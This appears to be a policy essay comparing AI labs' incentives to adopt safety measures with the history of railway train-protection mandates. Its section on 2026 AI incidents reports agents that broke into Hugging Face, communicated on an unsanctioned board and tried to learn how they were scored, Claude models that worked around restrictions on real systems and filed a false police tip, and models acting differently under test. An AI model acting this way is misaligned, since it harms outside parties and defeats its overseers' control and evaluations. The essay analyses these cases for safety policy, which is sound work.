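| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
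| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the game, Anthropic would adopt if its rival did, or if it had no close rival. It does not promise to delay when a close rival is careless, which is when delaying alone would hurt it most. A single secretive competitor could also release Anthropic from the second promise, because Anthropic would then lack strong evidence about all its competitors. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is much weaker than a commitment.

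OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

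Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described another effect of competition: the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could force a slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Still, a promise that makes a company reluctant to find dangerous capabilities can be worse than a weaker promise it can keep.

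Anthropic's argument is partly right, since a pause by one lab does little for safety if a less careful rival immediately takes its place. But any lab can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them will pause. Anthropic has put one check on its use of the argument. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the riskiness of other companies' models.

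Competition may not be the only reason for the change. Anthropic also says fixed lists of safety measures had proved too rigid for capabilities nobody has seen yet.

### Calls to slow down together

If competition keeps any one lab from stopping alone, the labs could all stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for this, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They said "intense competitive pressure" keeps each lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face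 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute found that the pauses AI companies have called for would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once under identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first. The proposals also did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

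In the game, a lab that adopts alone loses money, so refusing to go first makes sense. But a promise to stop if everyone else does requires nothing of a lab until someone can arrange a joint stop and check that the others comply. Investors and governments also have reasons to resist a slowdown. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and American policymakers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

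### Labs that slowed down alone

Labs sometimes slow down without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its model training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a delay to release. Amodei also said that Anthropic had recently held back some launches and limited its staff's use of a new model while it strengthened its safeguards.

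Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading, the company had been listed only since earlier that month, and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. Staffing is a better sign of what Anthropic will give up for safety. Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

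Amodei argues more broadly that caution can also win business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which labs copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

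In the game, this would reduce the $20 million that a lab loses by adopting alone, or even turn it into a gain. It probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about, such as publishing research. A technique hidden in the training process gives a lab less to advertise. Amodei also acknowledges that a race to the bottom is "very real".

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

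The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how widespread these doubts are. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would cost a lab sales, but the lab could keep competing because its researchers could still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Incident reports and audit standards

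Some safety practices, such as sharing incident reports, work much better when labs cooperate. Suppose a kind of dangerous behaviour appears about once every five years at each lab. One lab has an 18% chance of seeing it in any year, but if five labs share their reports, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it and warn the rest.

A lab that reports its incidents can look less safe than a rival that doesn't, so each lab has a reason to wait for a rule that makes them all report. American railroads couldn't keep their worst crashes quiet, because the NTSB investigated those crashes and published its findings.

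Labs also need common standards for audits. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence about them, but it can hardly get that evidence if every lab designs its own tests and keeps the details private. Host and tenant railroads had a somewhat similar problem, since both could have working equipment that was incompatible with the other's.

Common standards are only useful if they are demanding. Gallagher writes that Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a second, thinner framework that attaches no binding safety measures to its risk levels. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it. American accounting avoids this problem because an independent board, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules companies are audited against.

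Research on alignment has a similar weakness. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person assessed it, but a plausible explanation is that a lab that pays for hostile checking alone takes on an expense its rivals avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences make such checks a condition of publication, and that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for them.

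Labs have also made joint promises, such as the White House accord of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary. Labs can learn from such an accord what the others say they will do, but it doesn't change what a lab gains or loses by quietly doing less.

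### Making buyers pay for safety

Customers might pay more for a safer model if they could tell which one was safer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information about their models, training and decisions. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use.

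The researchers describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is about as good as the best current practice, and auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which the researchers recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

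Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. Its policy automatically requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

An auditor who depends on a lab for income may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a separate body to supervise the auditors, limits on staff moving between labs and audit firms, and new ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models or sell insurance for AI, so they may stand to gain from the proposal, but they also know the practical difficulties.

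Insurers could reward a lab for a good audit by lowering its premium. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of an insured loss of $1 billion, and an alignment technique halves that chance. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million a year, so an insurer that trusted the audit could cut the premium by about $5 million. A technique that cost $3 million a year would then pay for itself, even in years when nothing went wrong. This saving could help persuade labs to protect against rare disasters, since their own experience makes such protection look worthless.

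Insurers have few AI accidents from which to calculate premiums, and some have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. They also limit how much they will pay, so premiums would barely reflect the worst harms. A $1 billion policy, for example, covers only 0.2% of a $500 billion catastrophe. If a lab isn't legally liable for harm to outsiders, it has little reason to insure against it.

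Large customers can insist on safety directly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. A lab that adopted better practices would then win contracts that its rivals could not. Navaie also argues for purchasing rules, but concedes that they would not remove the disadvantage for a lab competing purely on capability.

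Private buyers are likely to pay mainly for protection against their own losses. A bank has good reason to want a model that won't leak its data or misuse its accounts, but little commercial reason to pay extra to reduce the risk of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. A government can take those people into account. But no customer can set terms for a model that a lab keeps entirely for its own research, so pressure to make that model safer would have to come from auditors, insurers or the law.

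## Accidents and the laws that followed them

A law can take away the advantage a company gains by skipping a safety technique. Congress made positive train control (PTC) compulsory in October 2008, 34 days after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The crash sped up the law, but the bill was already 16 months old, and federal investigators had been asking for this kind of equipment for decades.

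### From Darien to the 2004 appraisal

After the 1969 collision at Darien, the NTSB asked only for a study. In May 1986 a commuter train and a freight train collided, injuring 153 people, and a year later the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to require a system that would keep trains apart automatically. It put the same request on its first Most Wanted list in 1990 and kept it there until just after the 2008 law.

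Meanwhile, American railroads had been removing older equipment that did part of this job. In the preamble to its PTC rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (2010) explains that the automatic systems of the 1920s were expensive to maintain. As passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, regulators let railroads remove many of them. Several railroads went bankrupt, and few could afford replacements. In the 1980s the freight industry designed a modern system using digital radio. Pilot versions worked fairly well, but railroads never installed it widely, mainly because of its cost.

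The regulator considered a mandate several times and decided against it each time. In 1994 it told Congress that the safety benefits could not justify one. After the Silver Spring collision it rejected the NTSB's request to require train control on passenger lines, and asked a committee of railroads, unions and suppliers to study PTC. According to *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, a September 2008 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the committee estimated that PTC would cost the largest railroads $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of roughly $500 million to $850 million. That implies a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.4 for the simplest system and 0.1 for the most advanced.

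Congress asked for new figures in 2003. In its 2004 appraisal, the regulator found large public benefits only under one set of highly controversial assumptions, and the safety benefits alone were again small compared with the cost. It told Congress that "we believe PTC will be more affordable in the future". Its next cost estimate, made after the law passed, was $13.2 billion, though this also covered passenger railroads.

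The regulator spent about $40 million on prototypes instead of mandating PTC, and in 2005 it issued a standard for railroads that chose to install it. This policy protected few trains, but it helped produce working equipment. By the time Congress took up the bill, the four major railroads developing PTC had all chosen the same core technology from one supplier, Wabtec. They planned to install it very slowly because they had not found the money.

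### Graniteville, Chatsworth and the bill

In January 2005, a switch left in the wrong position sent a freight train onto a side track at Graniteville, South Carolina, where it hit a parked train. Chlorine gas escaped and killed nine people, and 5,400 residents had to leave their homes for two weeks. A similar leak at Macdona, Texas, had killed three people the previous June.

Graniteville was one of the accidents that led to the rail safety bill introduced in May 2007. The House passed it that October by 377 to 38, and the Senate passed a weaker version on 1 August 2008. The Bush administration objected to what it called an "arbitrary" deadline. It argued that the technology was unproven and that no one had shown the benefits justified the costs. The railroads' trade association offered to submit plans but opposed a fixed date.

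David Solow, head of the Los Angeles commuter railroad Metrolink, was among those who asked Congress for leniency. In July 2007 he warned a Senate subcommittee of "substantial cost" and asked for flexibility, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Crash reinforces lawmakers' push for updated rail safety systems* (2008). His worry was reasonable, since Metrolink shared tracks with freight railroads and needed compatible equipment.

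On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth and collided head-on with a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Investigators believe the driver missed the signal because he was texting. The line had no automatic system to stop the train.

The following Tuesday, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California blamed the railroads' resistance. "Well, how expensive is the loss of human life?" she asked the Senate. She and Barbara Boxer, also of California, introduced a tougher bill, with fines of $100,000 for companies that failed to comply. Neither of the earlier versions had penalized missing the PTC deadline. Twelve days after the crash, the House approved a compromise negotiated with the Senate, and President Bush signed it on 16 October.

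| Version | Who had to install PTC | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| House, October 2007 | The largest freight railroads | End of 2014, with up to two more years |
| Senate, August 2008 | Railroads with a poor safety record | End of 2018 |
| Feinstein and Boxer, September 2008 | Major freight and commuter railroads | End of 2012 on high-risk lines, 2014 elsewhere |
| Final law, October 2008 | The largest freight railroads and all regular intercity and commuter passenger railroads | End of 2015 |

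The final law covered more railroads than either the House or Senate version, including commuter lines like Metrolink. Its 2015 deadline was three years earlier than the Senate's but a year later than the House's. LAist's *House and Senate Reach Deal on Rail Safety Bill* reported that Feinstein was "very disappointed" with the date because she wanted PTC sooner. Four years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Dianne Feinstein decries effort to delay train safety measure* (2012) reported that she was defending the same deadline against attempts to postpone it.

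Congress might have passed something without Chatsworth, since both chambers had already voted for some form of PTC requirement. But their deadlines were four years apart, the administration was opposed and the session was nearly over. Congress had also let the authorisation for the regulator's safety programmes lapse in 1998 and not renewed it for ten years. The crash probably turned a weak mandate that might have stalled into a broad one that passed quickly.

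The Chatsworth accident led Congress to require positive train control (PTC), but it did not improve the economic case. At the official value of $6 million per life, preventing the 25 deaths would have been worth $150 million, or about 1% of what PTC cost. The regulator accepted that Congress had overruled it, and Evans quotes its statement that "Congress has in effect set its own value on PTC".

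### Ladbroke Grove and the British regulations

In Britain the mandate came before the famous crash. After the 1995 refusal of full ATP, engineers developed TPWS as a cheap and quick substitute. Dyer writes in *The future for UK train protection systems* that the project lost much of its momentum during privatisation and was much more complex and expensive by the time trials began in 1998. The government still decided that year to make TPWS compulsory. According to Hansard (2000), it laid the regulations and a cost-benefit assessment before Parliament on 10 August 1999. Railways had until the end of 2003 to comply.

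Eight weeks later, on 5 October, a Thames Trains service leaving Paddington passed two caution signals and then a red one at Ladbroke Grove. It continued for 700 metres into the path of an express, and 31 people died. The driver's warning system should have sounded three times, and he appears to have cancelled it each time. Railway inspectors concluded within days that TPWS would have prevented the collision, because a driver can't override it in the same way (Hansard 1999).

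The regulations that made TPWS, a stopgap system, compulsory date from 1999, but the inquiry that followed the crash did not report until 2001. *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a page about the work of Britain's rail regulator, reverses this order by describing TPWS as the inquiry's recommendation and then saying that the regulations made it compulsory. An earlier collision, which killed seven people at Southall in 1997, may have influenced the regulations, although TPWS would not have prevented it.

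The Ladbroke Grove crash first led people to act on information they already had. Inspectors banned use of the signal the driver had passed until Railtrack made it safer. They also gave Railtrack a month to add controls at the 21 other signals drivers passed at danger most often. Railtrack then promised to finish installing TPWS before the legal deadline.

The government also ordered a technical review and a public inquiry. Lord Cullen, the judge in charge of the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, and John Uff, the engineering professor in charge of the Southall inquiry, held a joint inquiry into train protection. In their March 2001 report, they considered whether to abandon TPWS and go directly to ETCS, the European form of full ATP. They decided to keep TPWS as a stopgap because cancelling it would not make ETCS arrive any sooner. They expected TPWS to reduce the likelihood of deaths from trains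 passing signals at danger by about two-thirds.

Cullen and Uff wanted the government to require ETCS by regulation as well. According to Dyer, all trains running faster than 100 miles per hour were to have it by 2010, while Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* gives 2008 as the date for equipping the routes they used. The inquiry accepted that full ATP would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis could support, but it argued that this should not be the only test, because the public regards some accidents as intolerable and ministers have to take that into account. It also thought the industry was too fragmented, and historically too slow, to install ETCS without being told to.

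The more ambitious recommendation made much less progress than TPWS. In 2002 the industry produced its own timetable for ETCS, and the transport minister asked the safety commission to review it. A government advisory body had argued that the first version of ETCS would reduce the number of trains on busy lines and push travellers onto the roads, which are more dangerous (Hansard, 2002). TPWS also worked so well that ETCS would have added little safety benefit. By 2009 very little British track had full ATP. The thirty-one deaths had sped up the introduction of TPWS, which was already designed, affordable and required by law, but they were not enough to get the much more expensive ETCS installed on schedule.

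### The deaths that lead to mandates

Few of the people who die on American railways are on a train. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016, an average of about one Chatsworth death toll every twelve days. Trespassers accounted for 58% of the deaths, and another 37% happened at level crossings. Railroad workers made up 2% and passengers 1%, or 75 people, and only some of those passengers died in collisions or derailments.

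The PTC that Congress required in 2008 does not protect trespassers or drivers stuck on a crossing. The law did not require sensors that would stop a train when a gate fails or a car is on the track. Railroads could add them, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that this might save more lives than preventing collisions between trains.

Among the accidents that PTC could prevent, Congress gave priority to those that had received the most attention. The law required PTC on main lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines carrying gases that are poisonous to inhale. The regulator wrote that this choice reflected the prominence of passenger crashes such as Chatsworth and gas leaks such as Graniteville. Two freight trains had collided at Anding, Mississippi, in July 2005, killing four crew members, but Congress left the regulator to decide whether to require PTC on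 lines with neither passengers nor poisonous gas.

The government did address the more common deaths, spending $220 million a year on making crossings safer. Evans found that deaths at crossings fell by 4.6% a year between 1990 and 2009. But PTC cost about $14 billion, enough to fund the crossings programme for more than 60 years. Railroads paid most of the PTC bill, so Congress could not simply have moved the money to crossings, but it could have required the railroads to spend it on something that saved more lives.

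Legislators had reasons to treat a train crash differently. The passengers are innocent victims, the railway is almost always responsible for a collision, and investigators can name the equipment that would have stopped it. A highly visible crash therefore does less to promote a safety technology that would not have prevented it. In January 2005 a commuter train hit a car parked on the track at Glendale, California, and 11 people died, two more than at Graniteville. PTC would not have helped, so the crash added little to the case for it.

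### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their security skills. METR (2026), which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Those agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

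Anthropic then disclosed the four cases described earlier, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The faulty test set-up was partly to blame, but Anthropic also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

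These incidents happened during tests and internal use, so a rule that applies when a lab releases a model may not cover them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal testing. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. They often have only days to test a model before its release, and they depend on labs for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need a railroad's permission to investigate a crash.

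The labs responded quickly. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As described above, it also delayed its next model and moved staff to security and alignment, while OpenAI paused training and introduced new safety requirements. Most of these changes put barriers around the models or gave the labs more time. The extra alignment staff may lead to better training, but Anthropic made that change voluntarily and can reverse it.

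Governments also acted, though in ways that leave the choice of technique to the labs:

- **California** sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.
- **The Federal Trade Commission**, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices.
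- **Britain** has proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

None of these measures requires a lab to use any particular alignment technique. The lawsuit could still encourage labs to use one, since a company that expects to pay for the harm its models do has more reason to prevent it. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry might have a similar effect, and Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to changes in how its models are designed. The British proposal is at an early stage and responds to wider fears of losing control of AI, not only to these break-ins.

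This was a fast reaction compared with the railways, even though the reported harm was only intrusion and disruption. California sued within four months. That speed gives some reason to think governments will not wait for an AI equivalent of Chatsworth, though suing one company over its conduct is much easier than passing a law that requires every company to install something.

Legislators who wanted to require an alignment technique would also have trouble choosing one. After Chatsworth, the NTSB could say that PTC would have stopped the train. Nobody can say as confidently which training method would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. It is easier to be sure that a barrier would work, so if accidents lead to AI mandates as they did on the railways, the first mandates will probably require isolation, monitoring and incident reports. Those would help with this kind of accident,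 though Chan warns that it is hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders.

### When the first serious accident could be the worst

Railways could learn from accidents because each one did limited damage. The worst crash kills people on one or two trains and perhaps some living near the line, but the country still has a railway, a regulator and a legislature that can act on what happened. It was still a terrible way to learn, since the NTSB investigated well over a hundred accidents that PTC could have prevented.

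The same process is much riskier if one of the accidents could be a catastrophe. Suppose that a government passes a law only after n serious incidents, and that each incident independently has a probability q of being catastrophic. The probability of at least one catastrophe among those incidents is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Nobody knows the right values for AI, so these are only illustrations:

| Incidents before a law | 1% of incidents are catastrophic | 5% of incidents are catastrophic |
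|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If q is 5%, a government that acts after one incident takes a small risk, while one that waits for fifty will probably suffer a catastrophe first. The formula treats q as fixed, which is roughly right for trains because a missed signal is about as dangerous one year as the next. For AI, q probably rises as models become more capable, so a run of minor incidents would be poor evidence that the next one will also be minor.

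This is an argument for acting before a disaster, but acting early also has a drawback. If Britain had required the ATP of 1989 across its network, it would have installed equipment that Cullen and Uff's inquiry considered old technology by 2001 and advised against extending. But that equipment, if kept working, would have prevented the crash at Southall and very probably the one at Ladbroke Grove. An alignment technique could become outdated far sooner than a braking computer. A law that named one of today's methods might force labs to keep using it after they had found a better one, or after it had stopped working on newer models.

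Congress avoided part of this problem by listing the accidents that PTC had to prevent and letting the railroads choose the technology. An AI law could do the same, for example by requiring labs to keep their models' unauthorised actions below a certain rate. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure that rate, which is difficult because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

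A government can also act on near misses, which are far more common than disasters. Britain had the information to do this before the Ladbroke Grove crash. Drivers passed 643 signals at danger in the year to March 1999, and the number of serious overruns had risen from 42 to 52. The inspectors published a report on this in September, and the signal at Ladbroke Grove was among the 22 that drivers passed most often. Yet the inspectors did not order Railtrack to stop using it until after the crash, which killed 31 people. The break-ins of 2026 are also near misses, and reporting them will protect people only if someone has the power to make a lab act on the reports.

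## Missed deadlines and avoided thresholds

The 2008 law gave American railroads seven years to install PTC, but they took twelve. They also reduced the number of lines they had to equip by moving poisonous cargo off some lines. Frontier labs have faced fewer legal deadlines, but they have promised governments they would do certain things by set dates, and the laws that now cover them depend on numerical thresholds.

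### How seven years became twelve

The railroads had to upgrade about 18,000 locomotives, replace 12,000 signals and install some 38,000 trackside units that transmit signal and switch settings to trains. GAO reported in 2013 that by the end of 2012, four years after the law passed, the railroads had spent $2.8 billion but fully equipped fewer than 1% of the locomotives. Of the four largest freight railroads, only BNSF still expected to meet the deadline at the end of 2015.

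In 2015 GAO asked 29 railroads when they would finish. Twenty expected to be one to five years late and three couldn't give a date. Five expected to have their own track and trains ready on time, but none was a large freight railroad, and some shared lines with companies that were further behind.

That September, freight railroads warned that they might stop carrying some toxic chemicals and bar passenger trains from their tracks unless Congress postponed the deadline, according to PBS's *Freight railroads demand Congress give them more time to improve safety* (2015). The PTC Extension Coalition (2015) told Congress that the threat of a shutdown was "very real" and that no large freight railroad had committed to carrying freight after 31 December.

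The warning put pressure on Congress, but it had some basis. A railroad that ran trains without PTC after the deadline would have been breaking the law, and several told GAO they feared fines, as well as greater liability if they had an accident. The fines were fairly modest, at $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish installing PTC on a section of track. But a shutdown would have hurt commuters and chemical plants as well as the railroads, so Congress could hardly enforce the deadline. A regulator would face the same difficulty if it ordered an AI lab to withdraw a model that customers relied on.

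Congress gave way on 29 October 2015 and moved the deadline to the end of 2018. A railroad could have up to two more years if by then it had installed all its hardware and acquired its radio spectrum. Nearly every railroad used the extra time. Only four, all commuter lines, finished by the end of 2018, according to GAO's 2020 review. The last railroads finished in December 2020, and the Federal Railroad Administration announced full coverage two days before the final deadline.

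### The railroads' case and the critics' case

The railroads' best argument was that Congress had required a system nobody could buy. A consultant quoted in Cotey (2019), *Why did it take so long to roll out PTC?*, says that making every locomotive work on every piece of covered track "had never been done before". PTC has more than 20 major components, many of which did not exist in 2008.

The back-office server, which passes information between dispatchers and trains, caused some of the worst delays. In 2013 most large freight railroads expected a final version in 2014, but suppliers were still testing it in September 2015. Laboratory tests also found two safety-critical faults in the software on the trains, and railroads had to suspend their trials on working lines. Trying to meet the deadline raised costs, because railroads took locomotives out of service twice, first to install hardware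 and again once the software was ready.

Government agencies caused some of the delay. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, learned that freight railroads had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required environmental and historical reviews, which include consulting Native American tribes. It asked them to stop building, and railroads said they lost at least a year while the two sides agreed on a faster process. In April 2015, more than half of the commuter railroads still lacked the radio spectrum they needed. The Federal Railroad Administration had ten specialists and one supervisor to review safety plans that could run to more than 5,000 pages, and the first review took about seven months.

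Money was a serious problem for small companies. One small freight railroad expected PTC to cost $32 million, as much as ten years of its other capital spending. Commuter lines had to weigh the cost of PTC against bridge repairs. Federal grants and loans eventually reached $3.4 billion, compared with the $2 billion that congressional researchers had counted in 2018, but the total cost was about $14 billion. The largest freight railroads alone had spent more than $10.6 billion by April 2019, according to Cotey. None of the four largest told GAO in 2015 that funding was holding them back.

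Critics replied that people were dying in the meantime. The Benicia Independent, a local news site, reported that after the Philadelphia derailment of May 2015, Senator Feinstein called a blanket five-year extension "an extremely reckless policy." She wanted Congress to extend the deadline case by case.

In 2018 the NTSB said PTC could have prevented 22 accidents it had investigated since the law passed. Not all resulted from missing the deadline. The Philadelphia derailment, for example, happened seven months before PTC was due. The best evidence against the extension is two later fatal accidents, a derailment at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 and a collision in South Carolina in February 2018. The Congressional Research Service notes that railroads were installing PTC in both places but had not yet turned it on.

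We can make a rough estimate of the lives lost. The regulator calculated in 1999 that PTC would have prevented an average of seven deaths a year between 1987 and 1997. At that rate, five years of delay would cost:

5 × 7 = 35 lives

The true figure is probably lower, because accidents had become less common and PTC was already operating on 66% of the required freight route miles by June 2018. The estimate also assumes that railroads could have met the original deadline.

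Most railroads probably couldn't have met the 2015 deadline. Of the five that expected to be on time, four had avoided the new system the big freight railroads were developing, and three of the four commuter lines had received state or federal money. This supports the railroads' complaints about untested technology and funding. But BNSF said it was on schedule in 2013 partly because it had worked on positive train control (PTC) before the law required it. The other large railroads might have been further ahead if they had taken their own earlier projects more seriously.

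Feinstein's proposal to extend deadlines case by case seems better than the blanket extension that Congress chose. It would have given more time to companies held up by a late supplier without giving it to everyone. GAO and the regulator had both asked for something similar. The freight railroads' association objected that the first company to finish might suffer, because faults in its new system could slow its trains while its competitors ran normally.

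### Audits, progress reports and the final deadline

For several years the regulator did not know enough about individual railroads to push them. It required annual reports, but GAO found in 2015 that these often omitted the railroads' problems. The regulator set up a task force that May. It later required quarterly reports and published lists of railroads at risk of missing the deadline. In 2018, after another GAO recommendation, it began regular meetings with all of them.

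GAO warned Congress in its audits, more than two years ahead, that railroads would miss the 2015 deadline. It also documented the railroads' difficulties and recommended more flexibility, which helped the railroads because an honest progress report can make a deadline easier to postpone.

Between March and December 2019, 24 of the 42 railroads stayed at the same stage of the work, although some made progress within it. In February 2020, the regulator named eight that might miss the final deadline. By March, two of the four railroads that had been stuck in field testing were trying out PTC on all their required lines, and a third had permission to start. All the railroads had finished by the end of December 2020.

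It is hard to say how much of this came from publishing names, because the regulator also had no power to grant another extension. Much of the equipment was in place by then, so the remaining work was mostly testing. But the railroads had been reporting their progress for years before 2020, and a fixed date probably made the reports more effective.

### Trains that ran at 79 miles per hour

A company can also avoid a safety rule by staying just below its threshold. In June 1947 the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railway regulator, ordered railroads to install automatic train stop, train control or cab signals (which repeat the trackside signals inside the cab) wherever trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more. *Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, a trade journal report, put the track that might need this equipment at 27,156 miles.

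A railroad could comply by installing the equipment or by limiting its trains to 79 mph. Railway Signaling's *Railroads Request Relief From the I.C.C. Signal Order* (1947) shows that some considered doing both. The Santa Fe had more than 6,000 miles of track with speed limits of 80 mph or above. It planned to install automatic train stop on about 2,600 miles, asked permission to keep running at 80 or 85 mph on other lines without it, and listed "reduction of speeds" as another way to comply. The Missouri Pacific was testing how slower trains would affect its timetable.

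According to *I.C.C. Holds Signal Hearing*, when the Santa Fe tried holding its El Capitan express to 79 mph between Chicago and Los Angeles, the train arrived 2 hours and 17 minutes late. A commissioner suggested that trains could leave Chicago earlier. Some railroads chose to install the equipment where speed mattered most. The Burlington decided to install cab signals from Chicago to St Paul and Omaha, and the Union Pacific planned them on 993 miles between Omaha and Ogden, Utah.

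It is uncertain how many of the 27,156 miles ended up with slower trains instead of new equipment. A contributor to an enthusiasts' forum, in *79MPH, Signaling, and 1947. Anyone know the story?*, writes that railroads slowed their trains "in most cases" because passenger services earned so little, but cites no evidence. The railroads' petitions support the weaker claim that slowing down was one of several responses they planned. The petitions were written within months of the order, so they can't show what happened in the 1950s, when passenger traffic was falling and the equipment became harder to justify.

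Running at 79 did make trains slightly safer. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a train slowed from 90 to 79 needs about 23% less distance to stop:

(79 / 90)² ≈ 0.77

But that doesn't help if the driver misses the signal and never brakes. At the hearing, a manager from Southern Pacific, which wanted an exemption, argued that automatic train stop was no more useful above 80 miles an hour than below it. The commissioner replied that "we may have put the wrong figure in" and wondered whether the threshold should have been lower. In 1983 the Federal Railroad Administration reviewed the threshold and kept it at 80.

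### Moving the poison gas

The PTC law required PTC on a freight line without passenger trains only if the line carried poisonous gas and more than 5 million tons of freight a year. A railroad could therefore avoid the requirement on such a line by rerouting the gas.

The regulator tried to limit this with a 2010 rule that started from 2008 traffic and let a railroad drop a line from the PTC requirement only if the line passed two further tests. The freight railroads' association sued, and in a 2011 settlement the regulator agreed to propose abolishing the tests. From 2012, a line did not need PTC if it would carry neither passengers nor poisonous gas at the end of 2015.

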